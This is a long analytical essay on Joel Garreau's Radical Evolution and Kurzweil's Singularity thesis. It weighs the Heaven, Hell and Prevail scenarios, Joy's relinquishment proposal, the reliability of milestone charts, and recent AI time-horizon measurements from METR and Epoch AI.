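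The chapter is strongest on motives. Garreau asks Goldblatt whether he is willing to fundamentally alter human nature to save his daughter, Gina. After a pause, Goldblatt replies that this "would be an unintended consequence". Gina is unsure that she wants a cure. She tells Garreau that her cerebral palsy is part of her, whether or not she wants to admit it.

### The Enhanced, the Naturals and the Rest

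To show what success might look like, Garreau imagines a girl who was in second grade in the early 2000s coming home for the holidays fifteen years later, during her first year of law school. Some of her classmates are "Enhanced", able to read a book in minutes and remember all of it. They call her a "Natural", someone who could have the same upgrades but chooses not to, the way a vegetarian chooses not to eat meat. People without the money or education even to consider the upgrades are "The Rest". She is writing a paper on whether a Natural can give informed consent to a relationship, or even a date, with an Enhanced when she cannot understand how his mind works.

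Garreau says this is a scenario and not a prediction, and that it follows from research already under way. Several details do come almost directly from the DARPA chapter:

| What DARPA was funding | What the Enhanced classmates can do |
| --- | --- |
| A "pain vaccine" meant to block intense pain within ten seconds, for 30 days | They never feel acute pain for long |
| Research on stopping blood loss by concentrating on the wound | One stops a gash bleeding within minutes by staring at it |
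| Soldiers who can make good decisions for a week without sleep | They stay awake for a week or more at a time |
| An attempt to send one marmoset's calls into another's brain through implants | They share thoughts by "silent messaging" |

Garreau says this picture could come about if "some of the engineering" works, but it requires the engineering in all four rows to work and reach the market. If each row had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be one in sixteen.

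A single enhancement would be enough to cause the inequality Garreau worries about if it matters in competition and some people cannot get it. He asks what parents will do when someone offers to raise their child's SAT score by 200 points. If every family buys, no child moves up the rankings, but if one family refuses, its child moves down. The Naturals' freedom to refuse enhancement may therefore be worth less than it sounds. In an earlier open letter on Edge, Garreau warned that if the Enhanced were easy to recognize, the resulting conflict would make racial and religious differences look "quaintly obsolete".

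### How many futures?

Garreau writes in Radical Evolution that "at least three alternative futures" flow from accelerating change, though some summaries of the book say he saw only two possible outcomes, heaven or hell. In the Heaven scenario, something far grander than humanity replaces it within two generations. In the Hell scenario, humanity meets a catastrophic end within about 25 years. In the Prevail scenario, people steer an uneven course by their own choices, and Garreau gives no date.

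Other readers counted more scenarios. *Radical Evolution*, a trade review in Publishers Weekly, lists four because it includes "Transcend", a later chapter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's review in Scientific American, *The Future of Humankind*, describes the Curve and the Singularity as scenarios too. Bostrom complains that Garreau does not separate the scenarios carefully, leaving it unclear whether all are meant as distinct possibilities. The complaint is fair, because the Curve is a premise that Heaven and Hell share, so it cannot be an alternative to either.

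Garreau also lists early warning signs for each scenario, but some are of little use. Bostrom quotes one for Heaven, that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage, which could happen whether or not a Singularity was coming. One for Hell is that terrible events are already destroying "large chunks of the human race or the biosphere", which is too late to be an early warning.

Garreau doesn't assign probabilities to his scenarios. In *Prevail*, he calls it dangerously wrong to assign them and then ignore the scenarios that seem unlikely, because rare events such as Pearl Harbor do the damage. This is a good reason to keep thinking about unlikely futures, but not to avoid probabilities altogether. A reader deciding how much to spend on preventing Hell needs to know whether its chance is nearer one in ten or one in a million.

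Kurzweil is the main advocate of Garreau's Heaven scenario, and he makes the same argument for it as in his own books. The scenario includes the conquest of disease and poverty and an increase in "beauty, wisdom, love, truth and peace", all happening more or less without anyone directing it.

### Bill Joy's case for giving up research

The spokesman for Garreau's Hell scenario is Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy's essay for Wired magazine (Joy, 2000), dates his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference. Joy accepted Kurzweil's view of the technology and thought computers might be a million times more powerful by 2030, but he was afraid of what people would do with them.

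He begins by contrasting genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes rare materials, large plants and closely guarded knowledge, so for half a century only governments could do it. The other three technologies mostly take knowledge, along with equipment that many laboratories will own. A small group, or a single person, could therefore cause destruction on a scale that used to require a state.

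The products may also copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a machine or microbe that doubled in number every hour, with nothing to stop it, would pass a billion copies in 30 hours. An accident could then be as bad as an attack, and nobody could undo it. Joy did not trust defensive technology either, because a system powerful enough to find and destroy rogue replicators could itself go wrong.

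Bill Joy concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited biological weapons as a precedent, since the United States gave them up unilaterally before most countries agreed to ban them in 1972. He also wanted inspections, and an oath for scientists and engineers like the one doctors take.

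The weak part of Joy's argument is the assumption that replicators would keep doubling unchecked. They need energy and raw materials, and they have competitors. Bacteria can double in twenty minutes and have not consumed the planet. But a germ can kill a great many people without consuming everything, and germs, unlike self-copying nanomachines, already existed when Joy wrote. His argument is more convincing about biology than about robots, although the robots got more attention.

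John Seely Brown, a research chief at Xerox, and the social theorist Paul Duguid replied that Joy had left society out. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) argues that technological prophecy suffers from tunnel vision, which makes the predicted future look unavoidable and remedies look too small to matter. In their view, society and technology evolve together, and society tempers where technology goes. Nuclear power is a good example, which Garreau uses elsewhere in the book. Bad experience turned people against new reactors, and few were built. But slowing nuclear power took years of public argument, and a fast-spreading replicator might not allow years. Relinquishment is also a social response, so anyone who believes society can redirect technology has some reason to take Joy's proposal seriously.

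In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000), who had worried about such dangers since the 1970s, expected that "we'll muddle through with only a few major catastrophes", whereas Joy's point was that we might not survive even one.

The strongest objection is that limits are hard to enforce. In his Edge letter Garreau reports that sceptics compared government limits on biotechnology to a rock in a stream, because laboratories in more permissive countries would carry on. Kurzweil made a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Near*. He accepted giving up narrow and especially dangerous lines of work, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild, but he thought that relinquishing whole fields would require a totalitarian government and would drive the research underground. Joy's own precedent supports this worry, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a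 huge secret weapons program for nearly two decades. But most signatories seem to have kept their word, and a partial ban still reduces the number of places where an accident can happen. Neither side estimated how large that reduction would be.

### Lanier's objection to both

Garreau's spokesman for Prevail is Jaron Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality" and founded the first company to supply the equipment to research laboratories. Lanier agrees with Joy that the new technologies could be deadly, and with Kurzweil that wishing will not make them go away. But he says that even if technology is on an exponential curve, its impact on society is not. Chip prices are plummeting, but he asks whether that is making anyone smarter.

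Kurzweil and Joy both start from a measurable quantity, calculations per dollar, and draw conclusions about change in human life, which nobody has measured. If every doubling of computing power brought the same amount of benefit, exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear growth in benefits, which is close to the "gradual ramp" that Lanier describes. Getting a phone with twice the memory changes its owner's life only slightly, much less than getting a first mobile phone did.

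Social change could also outpace growth in computing power, because some technologies have little effect until they cross a threshold and then have a large one. A translation program might do this when it becomes good enough to replace an interpreter. Lanier's objection therefore shows only that a chart of computing power is not enough to tell us whether social change will be gradual.

Lanier also doubts that software will keep up. Large programs get buggier as they grow, he says, and any nanobots poised to devour humanity would crash first. Here Garreau lets the other side answer. Vinge expected programmers to stop writing software line by line and start growing it, with techniques taken from nature. If people were "still plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015", he said, it would be a really bad sign for anyone expecting the Singularity soon. (By 2015 programmers still wrote most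 software by hand, though neural networks trained on data had taken over speech and image recognition.)

Kurzweil replied that his company's speech-recognition software cost $5,000 for a vocabulary of 1,000 words in 1985, and that by the turn of the century $50 bought 100,000 words. He conceded that software improves more slowly than hardware, and estimated that its value doubles every six years. That rate would give less than a sixfold gain in fifteen years, but the price per word fell 10,000-fold in about that time, halving roughly every 14 months. Speech recognition was an unusually favorable case, and faster computers must have accounted for some of the gain.

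Lanier wants to measure progress by how closely people connect with one another, rather than by computing power. He sees a long rise in connection from spoken language through writing, drama and printing to the telephone and the internet. His model for the next step is the giant cuttlefish, which displays moving patterns on its skin and seems to communicate with them. He thinks that if people could show one another what they imagine as directly, it would be a transcendence as large as learning to write.

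Garreau illustrates the ramp with crowds that gathered by text message, including the demonstrators who helped drive President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines from office in 2001. He also quotes people who found that constant contact made their friendships shallower, and the writer Howard Rheingold, who observed that terrorists were among the early users of the same phones. So more connection does not by itself mean that people are prevailing. It is also unclear how anyone would know that the ramp was rising, since Lanier calls the increase demonstrable but also holds that the most important human things have no units of measurement.

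### Does Prevail describe a choice or a slowdown?

Garreau tries not to advocate any scenario, but he plainly sympathizes with Prevail. That scenario starts from the principles that humans have an "uncanny history of muddling through" and that ordinary people rise to the occasion because it is the right thing to do. His examples include Britain in the Second World War, Exodus, and three works of fiction, *Huckleberry Finn*, *Casablanca* and *Star Wars*, which show what people like to believe about themselves.

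The historical evidence is weak for a different reason. Every society that can look back on its past has survived so far, so people would see a record of survival whether their ancestors were skilful or lucky. In *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*, Garreau (2015) writes that believers in the Hell scenario put seventy years without nuclear war down to luck, but that when a species "manages to create its own luck for millennia" one has to wonder how. For most of those millennia, however, no mistake could have killed everyone. The nuclear record covers only seventy years, and with a one percent chance of nuclear war each year, the world would get through that period without one about half the time.

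The warning signs for Prevail also mix human choices with technical setbacks that nobody chose. Some signs are choices, as when researchers turn down funding for work they consider too dangerous, or countries agree to slow a technology as they did with the use of nuclear weapons. Others are setbacks, as when Moore's law hits physical limits or software fails to keep pace. Garreau would count it as a sign of Prevail if chips stopped improving, even though people would then be spared the dangers of the Curve without having steered technology or shown any courage or good sense.

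Garreau's test for Prevail is also in some tension with the book's opening. He first argues that culture follows technology after a delay, often with a violent jolt, but in Prevail he looks for "little correlation" between exponential technology and the development of society. Both can be true if technology causes upheavals without determining their shape, though Garreau leaves the reader to work this out.

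In his 2015 essay, Garreau applied the scenarios to a new wave of alarm about artificial intelligence, led by the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. He objected to people presenting Heaven and Hell as predictions, not to using them as scenarios. He called the two mirror images because both map the smooth curve of Moore's law onto human history, one upward and the other downward.

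Garreau also changed the argument for Prevail by hoping that human connection was growing exponentially, which Lanier had denied. He reasoned that if dangers grow exponentially while institutions respond at their usual speed, the gap keeps widening, and people have a chance only if their ability to cooperate is growing exponentially too. He offered eBay, Wikipedia and the printing press as grounds for guarded optimism. The reasoning about the gap is sound, but it makes Prevail depend on another exponential trend with no data behind it. Lanier's original version had the advantage of not requiring cooperation to keep pace with exponentially growing dangers.

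### Transcend

The "Transcend" chapter covers transhumanism, the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. It features Bostrom, the sociologist James Hughes and the artist Natasha Vita-More, with the political theorist Francis Fukuyama representing the skeptics. Thompson notes that Garreau says the chapter adds "specificity, measurements and means" to the goal of controlling human evolution in the manner of Prevail. So Transcend is better read as a choice people might make under Prevail than as a fourth outcome.

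It is also where Garreau says what he means by human nature. He borrows the historian Felipe Fernández-Armesto's description of humans as "uniquely rational, intellectual, spiritual, self-aware, creative, conscientious, moral, and godlike". Fernández-Armesto calls this a myth, but Garreau finds it the most satisfying description he has come across. It fits badly with the rest of the book, because most of the enhancements he reports would leave human nature, defined this way, unchanged. A soldier who can skip a week's sleep, or a law student with a perfect memory, may still be rational, creative and moral. The enhancements could still change work, war and families a great deal, and perhaps Garreau should have claimed that instead.

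Garreau ends by asking whether people should stay quiet about their desire to escape death. He suggests new rituals for the changes ahead, such as a liturgy for a patient's first treatment to reverse aging.

### What the reviewers objected to

Newspapers reviewed the book favorably. *Raves*, a page on Garreau's website, quotes the New York Times Book Review as calling it "Captivating…brilliant…enthralling…dazzling", but leaves out the reviewer's reasons. It also quotes Washington Post Book World, from Garreau's own newspaper, which called the book a guide to big ideas about the future of the species. Some of the praise came from people who appear in the book. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, who is in the Hell chapter, praised it in Penguin Random House's *Advance praise for Radical Evolution*, and Bostrom, who is also featured, reviewed it.

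Besides doubting the scenarios, Bostrom criticized the book in Scientific American for giving biographical sketches about as much space as opinions on human extinction. He also thought that the Hell chapter mixed different kinds of worries. Joy feared direct threats to survival, such as bioterrorism, while Leon Kass, the chairman of President Bush's Council on Bioethics, feared that the pursuit of technological mastery would undermine human dignity. A perfectly safe drug that abolished aging, for example, would greatly worry Kass but not Joy.

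Frank Forman, an economist who reviewed the book for the Journal of Evolution and Technology, called it "more a collection of interviews than an organized treatise" (*Review of Joel Garreau, Radical Evolution*). He wanted to know who would get the enhancements, what would happen to the people left behind, and what would guarantee that artificial intelligence stayed friendly. He noticed that nearly everyone Garreau interviewed lived in the West. Even so, Forman considered the book the best summary then available of views on the technological future, and he shared Garreau's preference for Prevail.

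Thompson, writing in Zygon, a journal of religion and science, thought Garreau was too hopeful about people. He argued that human decisions tend to be self-centered, and that the book's reliance on DARPA shows that interests shape how the technology develops. Garreau's reporting supports this. When he asked Bielitzki whom the metabolically dominant soldier would dominate, the answer was "Everybody else." If one army can fight for a week without sleep, its rivals will want to do so too, whether or not anyone thinks it is good for soldiers.

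Thompson wanted two more chapters, called "Flounder" and "Limit". "Flounder" would fill a gap in the book, which has no chapter in which people have real choices and choose badly. Heaven and Hell are the good and bad versions of a future that technology decides, but Prevail is only the good version of a future that people decide.

### Three men or three arguments?

Garreau made the story readable by telling it through Kurzweil, Joy and Lanier. This also made clear that Lanier rejects an assumption shared by Kurzweil, the optimist, and Joy, the pessimist, rather than taking a position halfway between them. A survey of opinions might have obscured this point, but Garreau's image of a triangle gets it across quickly.

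But Garreau often gives a portrait of the man in place of reasons for his view. He traces each view to something deep in the man's character: Kurzweil's faith in ideas, Joy's lonely preoccupation with death, and Lanier's search for the connection he lost when his mother died in a car accident. He reports that Joy had divorced, left Sun and put his book on hold, and that his manner was "markedly flat". These details may explain why the men believe what they do, but they aren't evidence about whether a small group could build a replicating weapon. The exchange about software is much more useful, because Lanier makes a claim, Vinge gives a date by which that claim should look wrong, and Kurzweil gives a growth rate.

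Giving each man one scenario also hides how much they agree, as a comparison of their positions on particular questions shows:

| | Kurzweil (Heaven) | Joy (Hell) | Lanier (Prevail) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will computing power keep growing exponentially? | Yes | Yes, until about 2030 at least | It has so far, but it may not continue |
| Could the new technologies cause a catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
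| Should researchers give up whole fields? | No, only narrow lines of work | Yes, the most dangerous | No |
| What decides the outcome? | The growth of intelligence | Whether people stop in time | How people use technology to connect |

Joy, the spokesman for Hell, fits his label worst. Garreau describes Hell as a future that nobody can do much about, but Joy wrote his essay to get people to do something. One of Garreau's early signs of Prevail is that researchers "voluntarily stop working on topics they view as too dangerous", which is what Joy was asking for. If scientists had taken his advice and it had worked, the result would have been Prevail.

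## Do the charts show change accelerating towards a break?

Lanier objected that falling chip prices do not measure how fast human life is changing. Kurzweil offers another chart, "Countdown to Singularity", as a more direct measure. It plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web.

The horizontal axis gives the number of years since each milestone, and the vertical axis gives the number of years from that milestone to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step of equal length multiplies the number of years by the same factor. The milestones range from the origin of life, two billion years before complex cells, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, and Kurzweil concludes that first biology and then technology have been speeding up all along, as his law of accelerating returns requires.

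### A straight line from selection alone

Suppose someone in 2000 lists four events that happened 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years earlier. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years. Each gap is 90 percent of the age of the event that begins it, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Someone who lists events of the same ages in 1900 gets the same line.

| Age of event in years | List made in 2000 | List made in 1900 | Years to next event |
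| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1000 | 900 | 900 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1800 | 90 |
| 10 | 1990 | 1890 | 9 |
| 1 | 1999 | 1899 | – |

If the pattern continues, the next gaps are 0.9 years, 0.09 years and so on, which add up to one year. The first list would therefore reach infinitely many events by 2000, and the second by 1900. Both results follow from the rule for choosing events, regardless of what happened in the world.

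People may well follow a rule like this without noticing. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber observed that the intervals between notable events in 40,000 years of human history seem to shrink to zero within the next few decades. He asked whether this was "just a by-product of the way humans allocate memory space to past events". In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he suggested that people and history books give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they go. He added that this might be why there has never been a shortage of prophets announcing that the end is near.

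Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, from sources including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got a thicker line with the same slope. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the compilers, who were looking back from about the same date.

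The lists were also less independent than they look. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected them for his own work, and in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he admitted that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One had arrived without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One of the weaker sources was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class.

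Another problem is that most of the lists cover only part of the past. Suppose a geologist, an anthropologist and a historian each list ten evenly spaced events, the geologist from the last four billion years, the anthropologist from the last four million, and the historian from the last four thousand. None of these lists shows any acceleration, but when they are combined, at least twenty of the thirty events fall in the last thousandth of the whole period.

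### Two lists, one curve

The best evidence for a real pattern comes from a list of about twenty "biospheric revolutions" compiled by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which Kurzweil did not use. Panov did not know of Modis's work and used none of the same sources. Andrey Korotayev, of HSE University in Moscow, compared the two lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), and republished the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

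Korotayev divided 1 by each gap to get a rate in milestones per year. For Modis's list, the rate in year t is close to 2/(2029 − t). For Panov's, it is close to 1.9/(2027 − t). Both are hyperbolas, which become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential and did not notice that his chart contained a true mathematical singularity. The hyperbola accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in Modis's series, and the best exponential for only 28 percent.

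Korotayev had "serious doubts" about how both men had chosen and dated their milestones, but he began to take their lists seriously when almost the same formula fitted both. He thinks the formula describes a regularity that has governed evolution on Earth for four billion years.

A tendency to recall more events from the recent past would also produce this formula. If the rate is 2/(2029 − t), the wait for the next milestone is always half the time left until 2029, so each milestone is half as far from 2029 as the one before. Someone who picked one event for each halving of age would get the same curve, with the rate becoming infinite at the date the list was compiled. Modis counted his ages back from 2000. Replacing 2029 with 2000 in the fit lowers the share of variation it explains from 99.89 to 99.86 percent, so a curve that ends at the list's own date fits the data almost as well as one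 that ends at a future singularity. Panov's own method put the singularity at 2004, about when he published.

The two lists also agree much more closely on the curve than on the events. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. If both men had detected real turning points, they should have found more of the same ones. Since they agree only on the spacing, the agreement suggests that they shared a way of looking at the past.

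Some of the acceleration is real, though. World population figures don't depend on anyone's judgment of what matters, and the estimates that Modis and Huebner use imply growth of about 0.09 percent a year from the time of Christ to 1650, 0.27 percent from then to 1850, and 1.1 percent from 1850 to 2000. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population had followed a hyperbola for nearly two thousand years, and their formula gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026.

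The curve began to diverge from the actual population about a decade later. Korotayev's version of the formula gives 31 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. He expects the milestones to follow the same pattern, and reads the singular date as a sign that acceleration will give way to a slowdown, which he thinks began in the 1970s. One precedent is weak evidence, but this is the only hyperbola here based on a count, and population growth departed from it half a century before the singular date.

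### Why the break always seems close

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium, that people in any period could have drawn Kurzweil's chart and reached the same conclusion. He credits the blogger Kevin Drum with noticing that the line stops about thirty years short of the present. When Drum extended it, the line showed the Singularity already happening. This is because the horizontal axis counts years before the present, so a straight line sloping down towards zero reaches it only when someone draws the chart.

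Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin (who died in 1790) plotting the same graph in 1800 and finding that the Singularity was due then. Korotayev mentions a real case from 1909, in which the historian Henry Adams calculated when human history would reach a singularity and got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another.

Ordinary exponential charts create a similar illusion. If something doubles every ten years, the last decade accounts for half the height of the curve, whether the chart ends in 1900, 2000 or 2100. Extending the chart by a few decades makes the part that looked vertical look flat. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", but any generation could have drawn a chart with the knee in its own time.

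Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that he was comparing the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. Density at the horizon is finite, but high enough to make it hard to see past. This is a fair reply, because a smooth curve can still cross an important threshold. Water heated at a steady rate boils at 100 degrees, though its temperature rises smoothly until then. But nobody could work out the boiling point from the earlier slope. If the Singularity is a threshold, Kurzweil needs evidence about minds and machines to locate it, and the milestone chart doesn't contain any.

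Kelly criticises the chart but does expect a great change. He thinks people living through one, as with the arrival of language or writing, experience it as continuous and recognise it only afterwards. When he posted the essay on Substack, one reader still called the chart "a stunning visualization" that made technology feel inevitable.

### Has change already begun to slow?

Modis accepted the milestones as data despite their faults, but drew the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, shorter gaps mean more change per milestone. He then fitted two curves to the change per milestone. One rises by a constant percentage at each milestone, while the other rises and then falls, as the growth rate does along a logistic curve. The table gives each curve's predicted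 years for the next five milestones.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

On Modis's exponential fit, a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later. His curve is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time, because the milestones keep getting closer together. On the logistic fit, the pace of change peaked in the mid-1990s, and people born in the 1940s will have seen more change than anyone born before or after them.

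The exponential trend had predicted milestones for 2008, 2015 and 2018. Twenty years after his first forecasts, Modis wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three had appeared. He thought the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

The exponential fit failed, since change plainly did not become infinite in 2022. The case for the logistic fit is much weaker. Someone else might count gene editing or the language models of the 2020s as a milestone, and then the logistic date would be wrong too. Modis concedes that the slightly better fit is a weak argument. The turn in his curve depends heavily on the last gap, the 45 years between a cluster of events around 1950 and another around 1995. He also infers from the curve's symmetry that the universe will end in roughly 15 billion years.

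He argues more generally that every natural exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. By his figures, the exponential and the S-curve differ by 15 percent once growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, so by the time the difference is visible, only about a sevenfold increase remains. He adds that anything below about 10 percent of its ceiling is too small to affect society seriously, so a technology already changing society can grow only about tenfold more.

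Computing is a counterexample. By Modis's own account, the number of transistors on Intel's chips doubled every two years for four decades from the early 1970s, a millionfold increase. Computers were already running payrolls and guiding spacecraft when that period began. He also reported in 2012 that internet use in the United States had hit its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but it has since passed 90 percent. S-curves do level off, but fitting one to early data is a poor way to predict where.

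Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons laboratory, put the peak of innovation more than a century earlier than Modis did. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), he took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided each year's total by world population. A bell-shaped curve fitted to the results peaks in 1873. American patents per person peaked in 1916. He estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit and would reach 95 percent in 2038. He also allowed that the human brain might set the limit, in which case artificial intelligence could raise it.

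The American magazine *Reason* (2005) called the list of events subjective and pointed out that patents per head had halved by 1985 but were back to 75 percent of their peak by 1999. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* adds that patent laws changed a great deal over the period. It also reports some support for Huebner, whose counts correlate strongly (0.865) with those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray's counts also come from reference works. If historians give each recent decade about the same number of entries, measured innovation per head has to fall as population grows. World population grew 3.8-fold in the twentieth century, which would cut the rate by nearly three-quarters if the number of entries stayed the same.

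Dividing by population is also the wrong test of Kurzweil's claim. An invention does not become less useful when more people share it, so the pace of technical change depends on the total number of inventions. Huebner agrees that the twentieth century produced more of them than the nineteenth. He may have found that each new invention takes more people than it used to. That would hold back acceleration, but it would not show that acceleration had stopped.

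### The technologies that stalled

Kurzweil's charts of single technologies are based on measurements, so they avoid the problems of the milestone lists. But he mostly chose to chart technologies that had improved exponentially. He mentions that transportation has reached a plateau but doesn't say how many other technologies have, so his examples can't establish a general law.

Whether a trend has continued can depend on the measure chosen. Kurzweil's 2005 book included a chart of rising processor clock speeds. The fastest desktop chips had reached 3.8 gigahertz by the end of 2004, but only about 6 twenty years later. A reader commenting on LessWrong's *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* argues that this hardly matters, because newer processors outperform those of 2005 by about as much as Moore's law would suggest, even at lower clock speeds. That is true, but a forecaster who may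 switch measures after the fact will rarely be wrong.

Another commenter on the review complains that when Kurzweil talks about exponential growth in solar power, he cites the amount installed and not the watts that a dollar buys. Installations can grow exponentially on subsidies alone, without any improvement in the panels. (In this case the panels did get much cheaper.)

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, disputes the law of accelerating returns itself in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He quotes Kurzweil's statement that "a serious assessment of the history of technology reveals that technological change is exponential", but denies that past trends establish a general law. Becker argues that exponential trends end, including Moore's law.

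Kurzweil grants that the growth of any single technology ends, so he and Becker disagree about whether a successor always follows. Becker has the stronger argument. A law that holds for computing but not for aircraft, and for transistor counts but not for clock speeds, only describes the cases where it held. To test it, someone would have to choose a list of technologies before looking at their records.

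### What the AI measurements add

Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* calls the Singularity theory "fundamentally a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence". If so, milestones such as the Cambrian explosion are the wrong data for testing it. Researchers have had more relevant data since 2025.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a given AI system succeeds half the time. It calls this the system's 50 percent time horizon. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave these values:

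| System | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |

The horizon's doubling time was about six months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a little under four months from there to Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own fits give 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent horizon values by up to 20 percent. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80 percent horizon.

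These figures are much better evidence than the milestone chart. METR gives the systems a common set of tasks, so nobody has to decide afterwards which events were important. The horizon could also have stopped growing, whereas a list of remembered events will always cluster near the present.

The charts also show the growth rate itself rising, which Kurzweil's forecast requires. But after falling once, the doubling time might keep falling, as on a hyperbola, or progress might have moved to a faster exponential and stayed there.

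The Epoch Capabilities Index fits a single increase in pace better than continuous acceleration. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace held steady for about two years after it increased.

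Even this depends on the scale. A point on Epoch's index has no natural size, and a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of 80. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn the straight line into an upward-bending curve without changing how the systems rank. METR's horizon has a natural unit, but METR is running out of long tasks. It put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its data therefore can't show whether the doubling time has kept falling.

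If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it would pass 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the middle of 2028. That would be an extraordinary machine, but Kelly's objection would still apply, because nothing about the curve marks that date or any other as the break. Modis's warning applies too, since a logistic curve far below its ceiling would look the same so far.

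A time horizon is also a poor measure of how much of a job a system can do. METR's tasks are largely self-contained and have a clear way to score the result. Many jobs involve unclear goals, other people, and mistakes with consequences beyond having to try again, and most require a higher success rate than the 50% used to define the horizon. METR and Epoch also don't measure what people do with these systems. The horizon grew about ninetyfold between March 2023 and November 2025, but it would be hard to find anything in most people's daily lives that changed as much.

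## Does faster hardware lead to minds greater than ours?

When Kurzweil wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, he had no measurements of AI capabilities like those METR and Epoch AI now make, so he argued from the price of computing. He expected engineers to study the brain, copy its methods and run them on computers that had become fast enough. Most scientific criticism of his forecast concerns this part of his argument.

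### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who had co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain science, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. They thought a singularity might come one day, but not by 2045. They argued that running today's programs faster does not make them smarter, and that someone has to write smarter software.

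AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out three ways to get that software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all three to take too long.

Allen and Greaves argue that a "complexity brake" slows research on the brain. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance is harder than the last. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution and environment have refined each of the brain's circuits separately, and closer study keeps revealing more variation. Kling quotes this passage in *The Complexity Brake* and sees the same pattern in cancer research and macroeconomics. Allen and Greaves still expect the brake to release eventually, because the brain is finite and obeys physical laws.

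They argued that duplicating a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because a scan shows only how the parts are arranged. They compared such a scan to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which would not be enough to simulate flight. On building a mind from scratch, they said that children start with general knowledge and then specialize, whereas AI researchers had built narrow experts and tried to combine them. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes with approval, they predicted that this route would need many discoveries and perhaps entirely new research approaches.

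The complexity brake describes neuroscience reasonably well, but it can't be used to date the Singularity. If each advance takes twice as much work as the one before, but better tools and bigger budgets double the work that scientists can do in the same time, advances still arrive at a steady rate. AI Impacts similarly complains that Allen and Greaves offer no measurements, so readers can't tell whether slow progress toward a distant goal will take thirty years or three hundred.

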